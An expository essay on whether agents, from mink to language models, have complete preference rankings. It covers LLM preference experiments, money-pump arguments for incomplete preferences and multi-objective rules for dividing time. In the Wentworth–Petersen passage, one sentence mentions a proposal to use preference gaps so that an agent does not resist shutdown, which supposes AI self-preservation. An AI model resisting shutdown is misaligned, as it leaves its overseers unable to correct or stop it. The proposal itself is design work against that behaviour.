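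The result is different if the early seconds of a break are worth more than the later ones. Suppose a 5-second break is worth 8, a 10-second break 11 and a 20-second break 13. With no breaks, the rat earns 1 per second. If it takes a break after every 10 seconds of work, it earns 18/15 = 1.2 per second with 5-second breaks, 21/20 = 1.05 with 10-second breaks and 23/30 ≈ 0.77 with 20-second breaks. The best of these four policies is to take 5-second breaks and work two thirds of the time. The rat therefore divides its time even though it has a common scale and makes no random choices.

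Labour economists often explain why people divide their time between work and leisure by assuming that leisure becomes more valuable the more a person has worked. Niyogi and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because in their model the value of a break depends only on its length.

Niyogi and colleagues also found that a rat could divide its time between work and leisure even without diminishing returns. If every second of leisure is worth the same, but the rat chooses the length of its breaks partly at random, with more valuable lengths more likely, it will take many short breaks and a few long ones, and so divide its time on average. They derive the randomness from a taste for variable behaviour, which they admit is only an assumption at present.

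The model assumes that reward and leisure are measured in the same units, and Niyogi and colleagues did not fit it to data, so it cannot show that rats have a common scale. But it rebuts the most natural argument that they lack one, because a rat, or a program that alternates between Go and chat, could still be maximising a single utility function.

The model also predicts how long the rat's breaks last. At low payoffs, random choice with a constant value of leisure produces breaks whose lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which the shortest are the most common. With a logarithmic value of leisure, the lengths cluster around a typical duration. Diminishing returns can even make the rat spend a larger share of its time working when each reward requires a very long period of work, because its bouts of work get longer while its typical break hardly changes. Measuring these patterns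 could help to distinguish one utility function from another, but the predictions all assume that the rat has a utility function.

### Visits, durations and heavy doors

Researchers in animal welfare have tried to measure what captive animals value by making them work to get it. In an experiment that Jonathan Cooper and Georgia Mason published in 2000, mink could reach several activity areas through doors, and the experimenters added weight to a door to make the activity behind it harder to reach. An economist would treat the weight as a price. In the standard consumer model, a buyer chooses quantities $x$ and $y$ of two goods at prices $p$ and $q$ to maximise a utility $u(x,y)$, and cannot spend more than a budget $b$, so $px + qy \le b$.

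Grafen explains why mink do not fit this model well. If $x$ and $y$ are the times that a mink spends on two activities, the budget is the length of the day. A minute of one activity uses up as much of the day as a minute of the other, so the two prices must be equal, whatever the door weighs. If $x$ and $y$ are instead numbers of visits, the weight makes sense as a price per visit, but the utility then does not depend on how long each visit lasts. There is also no reason to think that a mink has a fixed budget of effort, as a shopper has a fixed budget of money, because the mink can push harder.

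The problem arises because the probability of selecting an activity differs from the share of time spent on it, as with Go and chat. A mink that eats for half an hour opens the heavy door once if it eats in a single visit, but three times if it spreads the same half hour over three visits.

Grafen's own model has the mink choose a repeating sequence of activities and the length of each bout. In one simulation the mink fed, drank and rested in a fixed order, and Grafen made only the door to the water heavier. All three kinds of bout became longer, because a longer cycle meant opening the door less often. Feeding bouts stayed exactly as long as drinking bouts. When he let the mink choose how to split 12 bouts between food and water, it drank less often but for longer each time as the door grew heavier. Although the mink's need for water was the same throughout, an observer might conclude that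 water had become less important to it by counting visits, or more important by timing bouts.

Easy conditions can also mislead an observer. When the simulated mink needed little food and water, it rested for half of the time, which was its ideal, and fed inefficiently because it had nothing better to do with the time it would have saved. Long meals in those conditions do not indicate a strong preference for eating. Grafen's model could help researchers avoid such mistakes, but it assumes that the animal maximises something, so it is a way to find out what an animal's scale contains, given that the animal has one.

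### Language models' choices between outcomes

Preferences are easier to test in language models than in mink, because an experimenter can ask a model the same question thousands of times and erase its memory after each answer. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. A few described activities, including an hour spent writing an essay on Hume. The researchers showed pairs of descriptions to 23 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, and each model had to answer "A" or "B" to say which outcome it would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

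They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome $x$ received an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$ to allow for inconsistency. The chance that a model would choose $x$ over $y$ then depended on the gap between their averages, measured against the combined noise:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}, \qquad \Pr(\text{model chooses } x) = \Phi(z).$$

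Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$, so equal averages give 50%. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The largest models chose in a cycle ($x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$) in less than 1% of the sampled triples. In questions with free-form answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

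This is fairly strong evidence that one ranking can cover very different things, because a kayak and global poverty have even less in common than Go and chat. But when a model must answer "A" or "B", its answer cannot show that it is unable to compare the two. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead defines completeness as giving no probability to any answer except the permitted labels, which a model could do while choosing at random between two incomparable options.

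When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option carried that label. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as indifference and count it as a 50–50 split, which also made the utility function fit better across many models.

Indifference is one explanation, and the small-improvement test could check it. If GPT-4o valued $3,000 and the car equally, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it still answered "A" at $3,100 and at $3,500, yet chose $3,500 over $3,000 every time, the car could not be exactly as good as both $3,000 and $3,500. The steps between amounts in the example are too large to show whether this happens, and once the analysis has recorded a 50–50 split, it cannot distinguish a gap in the preferences from a tie.

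Newer models give similar results on narrower questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But they fitted the utilities separately for countries, religions, animal species and policies, so this accuracy does not show that a model could rank a policy against an animal.

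Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the rankings affect how well a model works. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the models to make an effort raised the figure to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work. A scale that predicts a model's answers to questions about outcomes may therefore have little influence on what the model does next.

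### Evidence against a single ranking

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion about utility functions. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They varied the wording, labels and order of the options to rule out the usual biases.

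Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses $x$ over $y$ at least half the time, and $y$ over $z$ at least half the time, its rate of choosing $x$ over $z$ should be at least the larger of those two rates. Choices based on a single ranking meet this condition if the noise is the same for every item. In nearly all cases, the models violated the condition more than such noise could explain.

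This result and the rarity of cycles in *Utility Engineering* can both be true. A model that chooses $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ 80% of the time, but $x$ over $z$ only 60% of the time, violates the condition without producing a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also let the noise differ between outcomes, which alone can cause violations. Suppose three items have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only the top item's utility varies, with a standard deviation of 3. The middle item then always beats the lowest, but the top item beats the lowest only about 75% of the time.

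But unequal noise cannot explain every case. Chawla and colleagues report that GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues, the option with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time, so no set of averages can produce this cycle.

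Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones for different answers. Voters can produce cycles in the same way, when each has a consistent ranking but the majority prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In most of their comparisons, a mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although their method becomes less reliable when there are as many as five. For the jokes, the effective number for Gemma 4 31B was about three.

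An agent like this would have a common scale for each answer but none that holds across answers. However, the city comparisons show that inconsistent choices do not prove that the options lack a common scale. Populations have one, yet four of the seven models still needed more than one ranking to describe their choices. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Such inconsistency can come from muddled knowledge of a scale that exists. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated errors might look like several rankings.

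### Choosing a task and then doing it

None of the experiments above required a model to act on its choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. This is much closer to an agent choosing between Go and chat.

In one experiment, models chose between a batch of items and a batch twice as large. They chose the smaller batch more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the outputs were the same length. The difference was larger in more capable models. Another experiment offered pairs of questions from ten categories, and a third offered professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. A model typically had a 97% chance of choosing the most popular category of question over the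 least popular. Cyclic preferences were rarer in more capable models.

The most popular category for nearly every model was one that Wang and colleagues call "leisure". They let models write freely, then had a language model invent questions that would call for similar texts. People wrote the questions in all the other categories. The models also favoured well-written questions, so the style of the leisure questions may account for part of their popularity.

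AI developers have run tests of this kind too. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report revealed preferences, but only for Claude models and on five dimensions, such as a task's difficulty and urgency. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a design with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks that also lets the model opt out, and it sets the utility of opting out at zero. The opt-out shows whether a model would rather do a task than nothing, but it does not detect incomparability, because a model that declines both tasks may rank both below zero.

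A choice between tasks also depends on what the model expects to happen. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the utility of outcomes from the value of actions, and notes that the value of an action can change with the agent's assumptions about the future while its preferences stay fixed. A model that picks the shorter list to sort might dislike sorting, or it might expect to make more mistakes on a long list.

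*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) comes closest to measuring an exchange rate, since it made models weigh coins against content they preferred. Some models passed up options that would have made them more productive. One objection is that the models were only choosing between actions that yielded many or few coins. The paper argues that they would then all have maximised coins in the same way. But the models could also have differed in how well they pursued coins, and the paper claims only a proof of concept.

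Wang and colleagues presented each pair of options in a separate trial. Their experiments can show that a model picks concept explanation over product recommendations, but not whether it would still do so after explaining fifty concepts in a row. An agent that seeks a mix of tasks would switch and one with a fixed ranking would not, but both could make the same choice in a single trial.

### What agents do without a task

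An agent that works for longer with no assignment can divide its time. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents could store notes and send messages to an operator, and each cycle began with the text the agent had written at the end of the previous one.

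The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project and carried it out. In four, it designed experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it wrote philosophical reflections on its own nature. All the runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all the runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophical reflections. Grok 4 followed a different pattern each time. One o3 agent spent its ten cycles studying ant colonies, inventing an algorithm based on them, writing the code and looking for bugs.

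This persistence might mean that the agent had ranked its options and kept to the best one, but it could equally result from the set-up, because an agent that reads its own plan at the start of every cycle will tend to continue it. Szeider also kept randomness low, which makes repeated runs more alike, and his instructions described the agent as designed for continuous exploration. Wang and colleagues also gave their models free time, with web search and a command line, but limited each session to ten turns. Neither experiment offered a fixed list of activities or varied their rewards, and ten cycles or turns are too few to show whether an agent would settle into a stable mix of activities.

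## Whether an agent can choose consistently without a complete ranking

Sen's rule lets an agent choose either of two incomparable options. Each choice is harmless on its own, but a series of them could leave the agent with less than it started with. A common argument for complete preferences is that they prevent such losses.

### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that connects preferences with expected utility. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcome may depend on chance. Write $X \succeq Y$ if the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ if it likes $X$ strictly more. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms:

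- Completeness: for all $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$ (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$.

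Independence means that an agent that prefers Go to chess still does when both games have the same chance of a server failure. Continuity means that if the agent prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, it prefers a gamble between winning and losing to a draw when the chance of winning is high enough, and prefers the draw when that chance is low enough.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ represents them, meaning that $X \succeq Y$ exactly when the expected value of $u$ is at least as high for $X$ as for $Y$. An agent that cannot rank Go against chat violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences in this way, even if they satisfy the other three axioms.

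In the small-improvement argument, an agent has no preference between Go and chat but is not indifferent between them either. Completeness allows indifference, but it rules out this case.

Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without this axiom. He doubted that any of the axioms accurately described real people, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021).

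### A set of utility functions

An agent with incomplete preferences can use a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions instead of one. It likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$ only if every function in the set agrees:

$$X \succeq Y \iff \mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)] \quad \text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes an incomplete preference as the rankings shared by every member of a family of complete preferences. If the members rank a pair of options differently, the pair stays unranked.

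Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of this kind exists whenever an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness. Their proof assumes that the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does. The exact form of the continuity axiom matters more without completeness. Aumann (1964) corrected his earlier paper, reporting that one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds under a stronger continuity axiom, or if finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

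Two functions are enough for an agent that cares about Go and chat. Suppose it has three ways to spend a session, and that the split session scores badly because the agent loses time when it switches:

| Session | Go score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 0 |
| Chat | 0 | 10 |
| Split | 4 | 4 |

Go scores 10 on the first measure and 0 on the second, chat scores 0 and 10, and the split scores 4 on both, so the agent cannot rank any two of them. Since no option beats the split on both measures, Sen's rule permits the agent to choose the split.

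A stricter rule would permit only options that are best according to at least one function in the set. This rule would exclude the split session, since the Go session is best on one score and the chat session is best on the other. It would still exclude the split session if the set also included weighted averages of the two scores. With weight $w$ on the Go score, a Go session is worth $10w$, a chat session $10(1-w)$ and a split session 4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least one half, so one of the undivided sessions is always worth at least 5.

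Adding these averages doesn't change the agent's preferences, because if two scores are both higher for $X$ than for $Y$, so is any average of them. More than one set of scores can therefore represent the same preferences. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique in a precise sense that allows for such additions.

The choice between the two rules depends partly on whether the agent can choose by tossing a coin. If it plays Go on heads and chats on tails, its expected scores are (5, 5), both higher than the split's. If it has only one session, does not value gambles, and needs at least 3 points on each score, only the split is acceptable.

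The coin toss also shows a drawback of the unanimity rule. Both functions prefer the toss to the split, yet whichever way the coin lands, the agent gets a session that it does not prefer to the split. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* discusses the Never Worse Principle, which says that an agent should not disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative, and argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate transitivity. The unanimity rule preserves transitivity, so an agent that follows it has to give up the principle. Giving it up seems reasonable for an agent with many sessions ahead of it. Over 100 sessions, the agent can expect about 500 points on each score from tossing coins, while splitting every session yields 400.

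### The money pump

Suppose the agent has booked a 60-minute Go slot, which scores (10, 0). The server operator offers to swap this slot for a chat slot, which scores (0, 10). The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The operator then offers to swap the chat slot for a 54-minute Go slot, which scores (9, 0). The agent again has no preference, so it may accept. It has now lost six minutes of Go and gained nothing in return. After nine such rounds, it would have six minutes of Go left.

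This is called a money pump because the loss is usually a payment. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not involve such losses, and Thornley stresses that it therefore gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide that reason, but they need their own assumptions.

The agent did not have to make either swap. An agent with cyclic preferences is worse off. If it prefers Go to chat, chat to chess and chess to Go, it will accept a small loss to make each swap, because it prefers what it gets to what it gives up. Gustafsson (*Money-Pump Arguments*, 2022) calls a pump "forcing" if the agent's preferences require it to go along at every step. The two-swap pump is non-forcing, and he considers it a poor scheme for an exploiter, since the agent might keep the chat slot. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* also treats the money pump against intransitive preferences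 as more serious than the one against incomplete preferences. Still, the agent with incomplete preferences may lose its six minutes.

### Planning ahead and remembering refusals

One reply is that the agent should plan ahead. If it knows both offers in advance, it can see three possible outcomes: the full Go slot, the chat slot and the shorter Go slot. The full Go slot is better than the shorter one, so the agent rules out the plan that leads to the shorter slot and follows either of the others.

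An agent that makes a plan at the start must also remember it. Suppose the agent decides to end with the chat slot and makes the first swap. When the second offer arrives, it can choose only between the chat slot and the shorter Go slot. If it has forgotten its plan, it has no preference between them and could still end up with 54 minutes.

Thornley therefore adds a policy that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has given up 60 minutes of Go for a chat slot, it will not then give up the slot for 54 minutes of Go. It does not consider the slot worse than 54 minutes of Go, so the policy has not made it act against any preference.

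Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers will come, and it takes its own later choices into account. Suppose the agent turns down $X$ and must later choose between $Y$ and $Z$. If $Y$ is worse than $X$, the policy requires it to choose $Z$. That would go against its preferences only if $Z$ were worse than $Y$, in which case $Z$ would also be worse than $X$ by transitivity. Both later options would then be worse than $X$, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept $X$.

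Transitivity cannot be taken for granted. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choice data in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together. It notes that models with several utility functions usually drop completeness but keep transitivity, and that nobody has yet tested a model that drops both. For the agent with two scores, however, transitivity follows from the arithmetic. If $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ on both scores, and $Y$ is at least as good as $Z$ on both, then $X$ is at least as good as $Z$ on both.

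Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes this idea as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent rules out any plan still open to it that it likes less than another open plan. It may then pick any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, as long as it knows the structure of the choices ahead. He also assumes that its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker requirement than transitivity.

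Planning matters as much as memory. Under a cruder rule, the agent would swap only for something it prefers. It would refuse the first swap in the money pump and lose nothing, but it could also miss improvements that take more than one swap. Suppose it starts with the 54-minute Go slot and can exchange it for a chat slot, which it can then exchange for 60 minutes of Go. Under the cruder rule, it would refuse the chat slot and never get the longer game. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans, so it would make both swaps because ending with 60 minutes of Go is better than keeping the 54-minute slot.

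Petersen's results also cover choices that depend on chance. If the agent picks an acceptable plan afresh at each step, the results hold as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The results hold without this condition if the agent works backwards from its predicted later choices.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson rejects the idea that an option the agent gave up earlier should affect a later choice. He assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. When the operator offers 54 minutes of Go for the chat slot, the agent can no longer get the 60-minute slot, so its loss cannot make accepting the shorter game irrational. Gustafsson thinks the mistake is the first swap, which could lead to something worse than the full Go slot but not to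 anything the agent prefers to it. In his view, a rational agent would refuse that swap as a precaution.

This precaution defeats the simple money pump, but Gustafsson uses it to construct another. In terms of Go and chat, suppose the agent has the 60-minute Go slot and knows that the operator will offer these swaps in order, each only if the agent has declined the ones before:

1. a 54-minute Go slot, which scores (9, 0);
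2. a 48-minute Go slot, which scores (8, 0);
3. a full chat slot, which scores (0, 10);
4. a slightly shorter chat slot, which scores (0, 9).

The agent could keep its 60 minutes of Go by declining all four offers, but reasoning backwards from the last offer leads it to accept 54 minutes at the first. At the last offer, it has no preference between the full Go slot and the shorter chat slot, so it might choose either. At the third offer, it should accept the full chat slot, because declining might leave it with the shorter one and cannot lead to anything it prefers to the full one. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between 48 minutes of Go and the full chat slot, and again it might choose either. At the first offer, it should accept 54 minutes of Go, because declining might leave it with 48 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to 54.

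This pump is forcing because, given separability and the precaution, the agent must accept the first offer. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. He rejects the objection that nobody could compare every possible pair of options. He thinks complete preferences require only a procedure for comparing any pair when asked, just as a calculator can work out any sum without storing them all. This answers the worry about storage, but a designer who has no exchange rate between games and chats still lacks what the procedure needs to compare them.

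An agent that remembers its refusals also avoids the new pump. If it has turned down the full chat slot, it will not take the shorter one, so declining the third offer now leads safely to 60 minutes of Go. If it has turned down 54 minutes of Go, it will not take 48 minutes. Under Petersen's rule, it declines the first two offers and ends with either the full Go slot or the full chat slot.

The disagreement is therefore about separability. Gustafsson considers a version of this reply in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He accepts that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, and that it would block his argument if rationality required agents to follow it. But he sees nothing irrational about deviating. The agent's only reason to avoid the shorter chat slot was that it could have the full one, which is no longer available at the last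 offer.

Gustafsson may be right about a person who reconsiders at every step. A designer, however, chooses the agent's rule before any offers arrive. She can see that an agent without a memory might trade an hour of Go for 54 minutes and that an agent with one will not. She can build in the rule without proving that breaking it would be irrational. Thornley similarly distinguishes what rationality requires of an agent from what capable artificial agents will in fact be like. Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires, and he says explicitly that it does not matter how likely an agent is to meet such offers, but a designer would want to know how likely that is.

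### What the agent has to remember

Remembering refusals need not take much memory. The agent can forget any refused option that is worse than another refused option, since the better one rules out everything the worse one would. If it is only offered undivided slots, it needs to remember two numbers, the lengths of the longest Go slot and the longest chat slot it has refused. But it has to keep this record from one choice to the next, because an agent that restarts between episodes without it is in the same position as the agent that forgot its plan.

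The options the agent compares and turns down should be plans for the whole week, as in Petersen's rule. Suppose it declines a 60-minute Go slot on Monday, and from Tuesday on the server offers only 54 minutes. If the policy applied to single slots, the agent could never play Go again, because every later slot would be worse than the one it turned down. But the agent could have had both Monday's slot and Tuesday's, so they are not alternatives.

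Offers that the agent did not foresee cause more trouble. Suppose it gives up 60 minutes of Go for a chat slot, expecting no further offers, and is then offered 54 minutes of Go. Petersen's extended rule for such cases makes the agent keep the chat slot, although it has no preference between that slot and the 54 minutes. To an observer, the agent seems to have come to prefer chat. Petersen calls this narrowing of its choices "trammelling" and proves that it has a limit. If the options fall into separate classes, such as Go slots and chat slots, with every pair ranked within a class and none ranked across classes, the agent remains free to choose among the best options of each class, however many offers it receives. The proof does not cover chance events.

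Others think that incomplete preferences would disappear. *Why Not Subagents?* treats the functions in the set as subagents that can make contracts with each other, and argues that an agent with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them by committing itself in advance or modifying itself.

An agent without a complete ranking can do worse than it needs to on every score, even if no one exploits it. Suppose that on half of all days a Go session is worth 10 points on the Go score and a chat session is worth 2 on the chat score, and that on the other half the values are reversed. If the agent cannot rank the day's two sessions, it can toss a coin every day without ever acting against its preferences. But it then averages 3 points a day on each score, whereas an agent that always takes the session worth 10 averages 5 on each. To avoid this loss, it has to settle on its choices for the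 two kinds of day together. Once it has done so, it acts as if it had an exchange rate between the scores.

John Wentworth raised a related objection in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He argued that under Petersen's rule the agent still completes its preferences but does so at the start, by picking one of many permissible plans, and from then on behaves as though it had a complete ranking. The two were discussing a proposal by Thornley to use gaps in an agent's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown. For that purpose, Wentworth cared about what the agent would do, not which other plans it might have picked.

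Petersen replied that choosing a plan does not reveal a ranking. Suppose the agent can have 54 minutes of Go, 60 minutes of Go or the chat slot, and picks the chat slot. This does not show that it prefers chat to 60 minutes of Go, because it might pick the longer game if it faced the same choice again. By the small-improvement test, it is not indifferent between them either. An observer who assumes a complete ranking could easily mistake such choices for errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this point about the data developers use to align AI systems with human values. People usually have to state a preference between two answers, and a fully rational person who cannot compare them may then look less than rational.

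Wentworth is right about an agent that plans everything at once. If it can also randomise among a finite number of plans, then any plan that no other plan beats is best for some weighting of the two scores, so the agent's behaviour will fit a single utility function. But its preferences do not determine the weighting, so two copies of the agent could pick different plans and both choose consistently.

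### How many allocations remain

Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. It may walk to either, and one arbitrary choice is enough. An agent that divides its time has to make such choices repeatedly, and how often it chooses each task matters.

Suppose the agent has ten sessions to fill, with the scores in the table above. Two split sessions earn 8 points on each score, while a game and a chat together earn 10 on each, so the rules exclude any plan with two or more splits. They also exclude giving up a full slot and later settling for a shorter one in its place. But if the agent spends $k$ sessions on Go and the rest on chat, it totals $10k$ on one score and $100 - 10k$ on the other, so none of the eleven allocations, from ten chats to ten games, beats another on both scores. The agent may choose any of these allocations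 and order its sessions in any way, which makes 1,024 permissible sequences. A designer who wants four games and six chats needs a further rule that selects that allocation.

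## Multi-objective optimisation of a time budget

Multi-objective optimisation offers several rules that could select four games and six chats. Under each, the designer decides how to trade off the objectives, and an algorithm finds the division of time that follows from her decision.

### What Pareto optimality leaves open

Let $t_i$ be the time share of activity $i$. If the agent is never idle, the shares add up to the whole budget:

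$$t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n = 1.$$

Each objective $i$ has a utility $u_i$ that depends on how the agent divides its time. Once the designer has chosen each task's share of the time, she can turn the shares into selection probabilities by dividing each one by the average length of that task's episodes and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, if Go is to take 40% of the time and chat the rest, and games average 60 minutes and chats 10, the agent should choose Go for 10% of its episodes.

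An allocation is Pareto-optimal when no other allocation does better on one objective without doing worse on another. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) includes Pareto optimality among the minimal requirements for a rule that combines objectives.

In the simplest version of the problem, each activity serves only its own objective, and more time on it always helps. Every division that uses the whole budget is then Pareto-optimal, because one activity can gain time only if another loses it. This includes all eleven ways of dividing ten sessions between Go and chat. An agent can play Go 99% of the time or never play it, and either division is Pareto-optimal as long as it leaves no time unused.

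Pareto optimality rules out more allocations when these assumptions do not hold. If visitors bring only three hours' worth of questions a day, an agent that spends more than an eighth of its time in the chat room could move the surplus to Go and still answer every question. One activity may also serve two objectives. Suppose an hour of Go earns 1 point on the Go objective, an hour of chat earns 1 point on the chat objective, and an hour of reviewing games with visitors earns 0.7 on both. An hour divided equally between Go and chat earns only 0.5 on each, so no Pareto-optimal allocation includes both. Every mix of Go and reviewing, and every mix of chat and reviewing, is still Pareto-optimal.

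### Weighted sums

A scalarisation turns the utilities into one number for the agent to maximise. The most common one is the weighted sum,

$$S = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n,$$

where the weight $w_i$ is the importance of one unit of objective $i$.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies John Harsanyi's well-known argument for this rule to artificial agents. Suppose that the preferences behind each objective satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the agent's overall preferences do too, and that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good on every objective. Its overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the separate utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Even for an agent that meets its conditions, it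 proves only that such weights exist and does not determine their values.

Weighted sums also tend towards extremes. If every hour of an activity is worth as much as the last, so that $u_i = a_i t_i$, each unit of time spent on activity $i$ adds $w_i a_i$ to the sum, and the agent should give all its time to the activity with the largest $w_i a_i$. With equal weights and $a = (2, 1)$ for Go and chat, the agent only plays Go. Once the weight on chat exceeds twice the weight on Go, it only chats. At exactly twice the weight, every division scores the same. No choice of weights makes four games and six chats better than all the alternatives.

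Fan and colleagues imagine a logistics company whose delivery agent maximises completed deliveries and neglects some locations. The engineers raise the weights on those locations, but the agent then neglects others.

The sum favours a mixture if the early hours of an activity are worth more than the later ones. Let $u_i = a_i\sqrt{t_i}$, so that four times as much time yields only twice the utility. At the best division, a little more time must add the same amount to the sum whichever activity receives it:

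$$\frac{w_1a_1}{2\sqrt{t_1}} = \frac{w_2a_2}{2\sqrt{t_2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{t_1}{t_2} = \left(\frac{w_1a_1}{w_2a_2}\right)^2.$$

With equal weights and $a = (2, 1)$, the ratio is 4 to 1, so Go takes 80% of the time and chat 20%.

Now suppose the designer measures success at Go in units ten times smaller. Every Go score becomes ten times larger, so $a = (20, 1)$. The ratio rises to 400 to 1, and Go gets 99.75% of the time and chat 0.25%, although neither task has changed.

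A designer with a common scale would know how much a unit of Go was worth in units of chat, so she could correct for this by making the weight on Go ten times smaller. Without a common scale, she has no basis for converting one into the other. Even setting both weights to 1 makes one unit of Go worth one unit of chat, and the units may be an accident of how somebody programmed the scores.

### Products and the choice of units

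The weighted product avoids this dependence on units. It multiplies the utilities and uses the weights as exponents:

$$P = u_1^{w_1}\,u_2^{w_2}\cdots u_n^{w_n}.$$

With equal weights, the weighted product $P = u_1^{w_1}u_2^{w_2}$ ranks allocations in the same order as the Nash social welfare function, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. Multiplying every Go score $u_1$ by ten multiplies $P$ by $10^{w_1}$ for every allocation, so the best allocation doesn't change. For example, if $u_i = a_i\sqrt{t_i}$ and the weights are equal, maximising $P$ means maximising $t_1t_2$, so each task gets 50% of the time whether $a$ is $(2, 1)$ or $(20, 1)$.

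A third rule, the max-min or egalitarian rule, maximises the lowest utility. It also depends on the units, but in the opposite direction to the sum. If Go scores seem high, the sum gives Go more time because Go looks productive, while the max-min rule gives it less because Go looks well served. In the square-root example, the three rules give these shares to Go and chat:

| Rule | $a = (2, 1)$ | $a = (20, 1)$ |
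|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80% and 20% | 99.75% and 0.25% |
| Product | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Max-min | 20% and 80% | 0.25% and 99.75% |

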